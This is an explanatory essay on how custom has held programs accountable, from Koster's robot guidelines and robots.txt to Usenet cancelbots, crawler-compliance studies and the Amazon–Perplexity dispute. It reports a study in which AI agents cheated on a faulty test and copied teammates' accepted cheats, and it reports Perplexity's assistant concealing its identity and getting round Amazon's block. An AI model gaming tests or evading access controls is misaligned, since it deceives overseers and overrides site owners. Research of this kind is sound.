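Matplotlib's rule that a human must be involved in new contributions was not backed by law. Shambaugh could close a pull request that broke the rule, but he could not raise the matter with the agent's operator because he did not know who that was. In the early 1990s, similar community rules governed most of what programs did on other people's parts of the Internet, and they worked fairly well for a few years.

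A custom, or social practice, is a shared rule that a community upholds by approval and disapproval instead of law or technical force. It can make someone accountable for a program if four conditions hold:

1. People share a rule, so they can agree that a program has broken it.
2. They can see the breach.
3. They know whom to complain to.
4. That person minds the consequences, such as a bad reputation or other people's refusal to cooperate.

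Suppose ten research groups share a printer and agree to print long documents only at night. If one group's program prints 400 pages at noon, everyone in the queue notices, the cover sheet shows the group's name, and its members have to explain themselves to colleagues whose help they may need next week. Without the cover sheet, those colleagues wouldn't know whom to complain to. If the program belonged to a visitor leaving the next day, he could ignore their complaints.

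### Koster's guidelines for robots

Martijn Koster, a software engineer at the British company NEXOR, ran a web server that robots visited regularly. In *Guidelines for Robot Writers*, Koster (1993) asked people to consider whether they needed a robot at all, since it would use other people's machines all over the world.

Koster told robot operators to "Be Accountable", meaning that anyone the robot troubled should be able to reach its operator easily. Each request should carry the robot's name and the operator's e-mail address. The operator should announce the robot in a newsgroup beforehand, warn their own system administrator, and stay logged in while it ran. Koster advised against starting a robot and going on holiday, because nobody else could fix it if it upset people.

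Other guidelines concerned the load on servers. Koster wrote that fetching one document a minute was much better than one a second, and that one every five minutes was better still. A robot should remember which pages it had fetched so that it did not fetch them again, and its operator should be able to suspend it or make it skip a site. The operator should also publish the results, because the robot used many people's resources.

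A server's owner could see from its log how fast a robot was fetching pages, and could find whom to write to from the address in each request. Koster's sanction was publicity. He kept a public list of active robots, and the guidelines ended with good and bad examples. One robot, run from Imperial College London in January 1994, gave neither its name nor an address and reportedly fetched documents it could not handle. Koster later added that it had improved. He praised the spider that David Eichmann helped to run, because its operators had been easy to contact and had explained its purpose on their website.

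A bad mention on Koster's page was a mild punishment, but it could work because the community was so small. Eichmann counted only about twenty documented spiders in 1994, so the mention was likely to reach most of the people whose opinion a robot's author cared about.

### The robot exclusion file

The guidelines gave site owners no way to tell a robot to keep out. In *Important*, a message to a mailing list for Web developers, Koster (1994) proposed one. He accepted that robots "exist and will never go away", and said that the major robot writers supported the idea.

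The owner places a file named robots.txt on the site. A simple one reads:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /tmp/
```

The asterisk applies the rule to every robot, and the next line lists the "tmp" directory as one they should stay out of. The owner can also write separate rules for particular robots. A robot should read this file before it fetches anything else, but the file does not block a robot that ignores it. The server will normally send a forbidden page to any robot that requests it.

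Koster (1995), in *Robots in the Web*, explained why robots obeyed the standard even though it was voluntary. It was very simple to follow, and there was "considerable public pressure" to do so. Compliance could also benefit the robot's operator, because the file could warn robots away from "black holes", where a site generated an endless series of pages, each linking to the next.

By 1995, according to Koster, most robot writers had adopted his guidelines and fewer robots were upsetting people. He based this on his own impression rather than a count. In the week he wrote his 1995 paper, a robot crashed his server by making 170 requests in a row.

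Koster was much more worried about robots that ordinary users would run themselves. An author could not fix a bug in every copy, because some users would never install the new version. Some people would also misuse the robots through ignorance or arrogance. He compared such a robot to someone looking for a book by walking into every shop in the area. He also thought these robots seemed unfair because, unlike robots that build a public index, they gave nothing back to the community. He thought nobody should distribute them to users, and reported that people had persuaded at least some authors to cancel releases. That was an impressive result for a custom, but it depended on there being few authors to persuade.

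### Eichmann's two sets of rules

Eichmann's *Ethical Web Agents* assumes that "there are no reasonable means of preventing" the proliferation of Web agents, because they were easy to build and the Web was too chaotic for people to do without them. He expected people to go on using agents even if they had to make them imitate human visitors to avoid detection, so he thought the useful question was how agents should behave.

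Eichmann took his model from Usenet, whose users had developed a consensus over the years on how to create a newsgroup and what was acceptable in each one. In his view, the only true constraint was peer pressure on an offender and on the offender's system administrator. The administrator mattered because he could close the account of an offender who ignored the pressure.

Eichmann also considered four laws that Oren Etzioni and Daniel Weld had proposed for software robots: do no destructive damage, leave things as you found them, use scarce resources sparingly, and do not let a client's instructions have unanticipated results. He thought neither these laws nor Koster's guidelines quite suited what the Web was becoming. His own proposal distinguished service agents, which build something for many people, such as a search index, from user agents, which act for one person.

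| Rule | Service agent | User agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Others can readily notice its activity and trace it to its operator | Others can readily notice its activity and trace it to its user |
| Moderation | Its pace suits the server and the network | The same |
| Openness | It shares what it collects, and more widely if it collects more | – |
| Respect | It obeys the limits that server operators set | – |
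| Authority | Its service is accurate and up to date | – |
| Appropriateness | – | It puts the right questions to the right servers |
| Vigilance | – | It does not let a user's request have unanticipated consequences |

Eichmann recognised that authority conflicts with some of the other rules for service agents. A robot that fetches one page a minute needs 10 days to read a site of 14,400 pages, and one that fetches a page every five minutes needs 50. By then the first pages may have changed, and Koster thought that running a robot again every two months was probably too often. An index that leaves out every site whose owner objects will also have gaps. Eichmann called for a balance but did not say how to strike it. He argued that nobody will use a service agent that lacks authority, but that a renegade one does as much damage as it saves.

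The identity rule has a different problem, which follows from his prediction about disguise. If a site blocks every agent that identifies itself, only dishonest operators keep access. The rule can last only if sites give operators a reason to follow it, such as faster service or access at all.

The rules for user agents do not include respect. This may be reasonable, because a person's agent arguably should be able to go wherever the person can. But the rules leave open whether a shop that welcomes a customer may turn away her agent, a question Amazon and the AI company Perplexity are now disputing in court.

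### ARMM and the customs of Usenet

Usenet itself had a famous accident with an automatic program. Richard Depew, a user in Ohio, objected to the growing number of anonymous messages and wrote a program called ARMM (Automated Retroactive Minimal Moderation) to deal with them. On the night of 30 March 1993 he ran a version that did not recognise its own messages. It posted a reply, then kept replying to its own replies, and put about 200 messages into news.admin.policy, a newsgroup about running Usenet. Each message added to the subject line and other headers of the one before, so the later ones opened with screens of repeated text.

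Depew apologised publicly for the flood. He could hardly have avoided answering for it, since his name was on the program and the people he had annoyed ran the network. No court or registry was involved. But the apology did not compensate anyone who paid by volume for a Usenet connection, or settle whether he should have been moderating other people's messages at all.

That question arose because of how Usenet worked. It had no central computer, so each server kept its own copies of messages and passed them on to its neighbours. Someone who regretted a message could send a "cancel" message, a request for every server to delete it. Most servers could not reliably check who had sent the request, so anyone could cancel a stranger's message by forging the author's address, and a program could do this thousands of times.

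In 1994 two American lawyers, Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, advertised their immigration services in thousands of newsgroups, and some users began to write programs that cancelled mass advertising. Most people wanted the advertising gone but did not want strangers to censor them. The cancellers gradually adopted customs that made their work tolerable:

- They cancelled messages for their quantity, never for the opinions in them.
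- They labelled each cancellation in a standard way, so that a server's operator could choose to ignore it.
- They announced what they had cancelled and gave an address for complaints.

To measure quantity they used the Breidbart index, named after Seth Breidbart. For each copy of a message, one takes the square root of the number of newsgroups it appeared in, and then adds up the results:

BI = √*n*₁ + √*n*₂ + … + √*n*ₖ

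Custom normally allowed a message to be cancelled once its index reached 20 within 45 days. Twenty separate copies, each posted to one newsgroup, score 20 in total. Five copies that each appear in 16 newsgroups also score 5 × √16 = 20. A single copy sent to 100 newsgroups scores only 10. The square root lowers the score for this last method because a server stores such a message once, and a reader's software can avoid showing it twice.

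The index was useful because anyone could check the arithmetic without judging the message. If a canceller deleted something that scored 6, everyone could see that the canceller had broken the rule. Depew's program had a much more contentious target, because many people thought anonymous messages were legitimate.

One of the best-known cancellers used the name Cancelmoose and never revealed who they were. People accepted this because Cancelmoose answered mail, explained each cancellation and had a reputation to lose. Customs can therefore work without a legal name if someone will answer for what was done. Another anonymous canceller, known as the Cancelbunny, deleted messages from a newsgroup that discussed Scientology. The Cancelbunny did not want the community's approval, so disapproval had no effect. Users could only detect the deletions and post the messages again.

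### Measuring whether crawlers obey

Robots could hide their identity just as easily. Selberg (1996), replying in *Re* to a discussion of agents that ignored the exclusion file, conceded that a program could give a false name. He still thought that "e-mail and discourse should be the answer" to abuse, because he considered trying to authenticate everyone a waste of effort. His remedy works when the abuser has given a real address.

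In *The Ethicality of Web Crawlers*, Sun, Councill and Giles (2010) measured how crawlers respond to websites' rules. They set up a group of websites as a trap, each with a different exclusion file or related rule, and recorded what visiting crawlers did. One site listed a forbidden directory. On another, they later changed the rules to see whether crawlers would detect the change. On a third, the requested delay between visits was 200 seconds, and two months later they raised it to 18,000 seconds (five hours).

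| Rule | Probability that a crawler broke or misread it |
|---|---|
| Stay out of a site that refuses access to its exclusion file | 9.4% |
| Wait between visits | 6.8% |
| Follow the first of two contradictory lines about a directory | 5.6% |
| Notice that the rules have changed | 1.9% |
| Stay out of a forbidden directory | 1.0% |
| Stay out of a forbidden directory that no page links to | 0% |

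Crawlers therefore mostly obeyed the simplest and oldest request. They did worse on rules that were ambiguous or missing from the original standard. Some of these failures look unintentional, but Google's crawler resolved contradictions in the way that let it collect more pages. It also ignored the requested delay, although its visits were usually further apart than the delay required. Sun and Councill suggested that Google's policy makers might have believed their policy was better than the site owners'.

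The ranking of crawlers depended on the measure. Google's main crawler broke or misread seven kinds of rule, and the little-known HyperEstraier six. But on a scale from 0 to 1 for how much forbidden content they entered, Google's scored 0.003 and HyperEstraier 0.956. The second measure is more useful to a site's owner, who cares more about how many private pages a crawler took than how many kinds of rule it broke.

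Experimental sites may have had too little content to make breaking the rules worthwhile for crawlers. When Sun and Councill examined the logs of four working websites, they found that crawlers broke or misread the rules in between 0% and 11% of visits, depending on the site. In one day's log from an academic library, they found 46 crawlers that identified themselves as Google's but did not come from Google's addresses, so a site owner who complained to Google about them would have contacted the wrong company.

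By 2025 AI companies were collecting web pages to train models and answer users' questions, and some websites had gone offline under the load. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, analysed 3.9 million requests to 36 websites at their institution over 40 days. They identified 130 bots by the names they gave. On one busy site, they tested three increasingly strict versions of the robots.txt exclusion file for two weeks each.

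Compliance fell as the rules became stricter. Crawlers that gather data for search-engine marketing complied most, and search-engine crawlers were among the worst. AI assistants and crawlers that collect AI training data fell in between, while AI search crawlers rarely read the file. An earlier and much smaller study, which Kim and colleagues describe, found better compliance. Of the seven AI bots that visited its site, six respected the file, as their operators had promised. The seventh belonged to ByteDance, which had made no such promise, and it did not respect the file.

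The decline in compliance under stricter rules is a bad sign for the custom. A crawler loses the pages if it obeys a request to stay out, whereas slowing down only delays it a little. If operators obey only when they lose little by it, the file mainly protects sites that need little protection. The study covered a single institution and tested its three versions one after another, so other changes during those weeks may have affected the results. Impostors may also have made some honest bots look less compliant than they were.

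Site owners are still adding to the file, and their requests have become more specific. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026), a November study, examines how the files on start-up companies' websites treat crawlers for AI search and AI training. It describes a new line from the network company Cloudflare that lets an owner state separate preferences for search, use in AI answers and training. It also cites a study that found a small but growing number of sites inviting AI crawlers. These details help an honest operator learn what a site's owner would accept, but a crawler that never reads the file will miss them.

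### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account and shop there at her request. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not authorised to use the store. Perplexity declined to include a name in the assistant's requests that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

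PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* gives Amazon's account of what followed. Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got round it. Amazon contacted Perplexity's chief executive twice in September, and he did not deny that Comet was entering the store without identifying itself. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reported that Amazon sued in November, accusing Perplexity of computer fraud.

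If Amazon's account is right, it tried the customary remedies before it sued. It knew about the breach and whom to complain to, and it had that person's attention. But Perplexity didn't accept the rule and had little to fear from Amazon's disapproval, since Perplexity's own customers wanted the assistant to work. The weakness in Eichmann's identity rule is that naming the assistant would have made it easier for Amazon to block.

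Comet also follows that rule only in part. Eichmann wanted people to be able to notice a user agent's activity and trace it to its user. A purchase through Comet is easy to trace because it appears in the customer's account. But Amazon cannot readily tell that a program made the purchase, so if the order is wrong, Amazon's records may not show whether the customer or the assistant chose the item.

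The courts have mostly discussed the narrower question of whether Perplexity needed Amazon's permission even if users had allowed the access. On 9 March 2026 a district court found that it probably did, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), and ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon's store while the case continued. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit put the order on hold about a week later and overturned it on 4 August.

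The main claim relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the statute under which a jury convicted Morris for his worm. McCarthy (2026) explained in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the appeals court held that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". On the evidence so far, the users, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for using an agent.

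The ruling does not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways for what the assistant does, and it leaves Amazon free to regulate its store through its terms of service for users. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman pointed out that this may shift the legal risk to users. He thought sites need some power to exclude hostile visitors, but expected them to claim more of it than they should.

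On 10 September the appeals court again rejected Amazon's attempt to block the assistant (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint, which relies more on contract law than on hacking law, and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The case is now back in the district court, and no court has finally decided whether a shopping agent must identify itself.

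Amazon had meanwhile blocked Muse, an assistant from Meta. It also accused Muse of not identifying itself and of apparently storing customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse could use such details without seeing them. An Amazon spokesperson said that applications which shop for customers should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions". These demands amount to Eichmann's rules of identity and respect, but he had asked for respect only from service agents. Amazon has a stronger case for demanding openness than for demanding obedience. Disclosure does the customer little harm if the shop still serves her, and it helps to sort out mistakes. A general right to refuse agents would let a shop with a large market share keep customers away from programs that compare its prices with its rivals'.

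### Agents with a philosophy of their own

In all these cases, the custom influences a person, who then changes the program. In *Philosophical Agents*, Rose and Huhns (2001) proposed building ethics into the agents themselves. They expected agents to become too complex for users to understand in detail, but thought people could trust agents to act alone if the agents followed principles that people understood and agreed with. The agents' design would also include laws and ways to punish offenders.

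For agents on a space mission, they suggested seven principles in order of priority. An agent should:

1. not harm the mission;
2. not harm the other participants;
3. not harm itself;
4. make progress towards the mission's goals;
5. follow established conventions;
6. make progress towards its own goals;
7. operate efficiently.

Higher principles override lower ones. For example, if a team's leader fails and there is no time to vote, the agents can follow a convention that the most senior one takes over.

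Because the order ranks conventions below progress towards the goal, an agent whose mission is to index the Web would have to ignore an exclusion file that slowed it down, unless its designer had defined the mission to include staying on good terms with site owners. Whether an agent follows conventions therefore depends largely on the description of its mission, which its users may never see.

Rose and Huhns also considered whether many agents with the same principles might all fail together. They thought this would not happen if the agents were intelligent enough to learn. Like identical twins, the agents would have different experiences and come to reason differently, and this diversity would make the group robust.

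A November 2026 experiment found that shared experience can have the opposite effect. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that correct code would fail it. If a test wrongly expects an adding program to answer 5 for 2 + 2, an agent can submit correct code and fail, report the fault, or cheat by writing code that answers 5. The instructions forbade cheating. The full study included 17 experiments with 20,111 agents.

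When working alone, 7% of the agents cheated. In teams, each agent could read what its teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The agents had the same model and the same written rule in both cases, but those that saw cheating accepted mostly followed that practice instead of the written rule.

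Agents kept cheating even when a reviewer rejected the cheats. In one experiment an AI reviewer accepted only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, also cheated. Vaid suggests that an "accepted" label may act as permission, since agents often gave it as their reason. Vaid also suggests that the record shows agents a method that works, which would explain why many copied a cheat labelled "rejected".

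This is a serious problem for governing agents by custom. Koster could publish examples of bad robots because their authors were embarrassed and other authors learned what to avoid. Among these agents, publishing the offence taught others how to commit it, and the label carried no penalty that mattered to the offender. Removing the cheating code from the shared record and leaving only a warning would probably be safer.

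Warnings did help. In one set of teams, a message from an honest agent that named the faulty test and the rule reduced the number of cheats from 54 out of 84 to 18. In another, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did after one warning and 2 after two. Warnings worked less well once the system had accepted a cheat. In that case, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

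Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. Three rounds after the cheat first appeared, 30% of agents were cheating when the honest agents kept quiet, and 12% when they posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. An agent can therefore follow a written rule when its teammates do not, as Rose and Huhns had hoped, but a user cannot assume that it will. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and the researcher planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the percentages may not apply to other kinds of work.

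The habit also faded quickly when the agents changed. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figure was 39%. Habits, good or bad, may not last long among agents that start afresh, so people would have to supply the custom again each time through the instructions, the tests and the record.

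### When custom is enough

Custom relies on disapproval, which usually comes after the event, so it is enough when the harm is small and easy to repair. If a robot overloads a server for an afternoon, its operator can put that right by apologizing and slowing the robot down. An apology cannot repair the harm when an agent publishes someone's medical records, so a person who lets an agent handle such records needs enforced limits beforehand.

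Following the rule must also be less of a burden than enduring disapproval. In 1994, most robot authors could easily wait a minute between pages to keep the goodwill of people they dealt with every week. For a company whose product depends on the pages it collects, staying out of a site may be expensive, and the owner of a small site has no practical way to punish it for ignoring the rule. A large site can refuse to do business with the company or block its agents, but it is then relying on commercial or technical power more than on custom.

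Customs do not restrain people who gain by hiding their identity, as the operators of the fake Google crawlers did. Verified identity can help because it gives others someone to complain to, but it would not have settled the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, which knew each other's identity and disagreed about the rule. When a community cannot agree on a rule, a court or legislature may have to choose one.

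A custom can be evidence of reasonable care in court even if many operators ignore it. If an AI crawler crashes a site's server, the site owner could point out that the robots.txt exclusion file has existed since 1994 and takes little effort to read. The crawler's operator might reply that many of its competitors don't read it either. That defence is weak if the competitors are careless too, but it becomes more persuasive as more operators stop reading the file.
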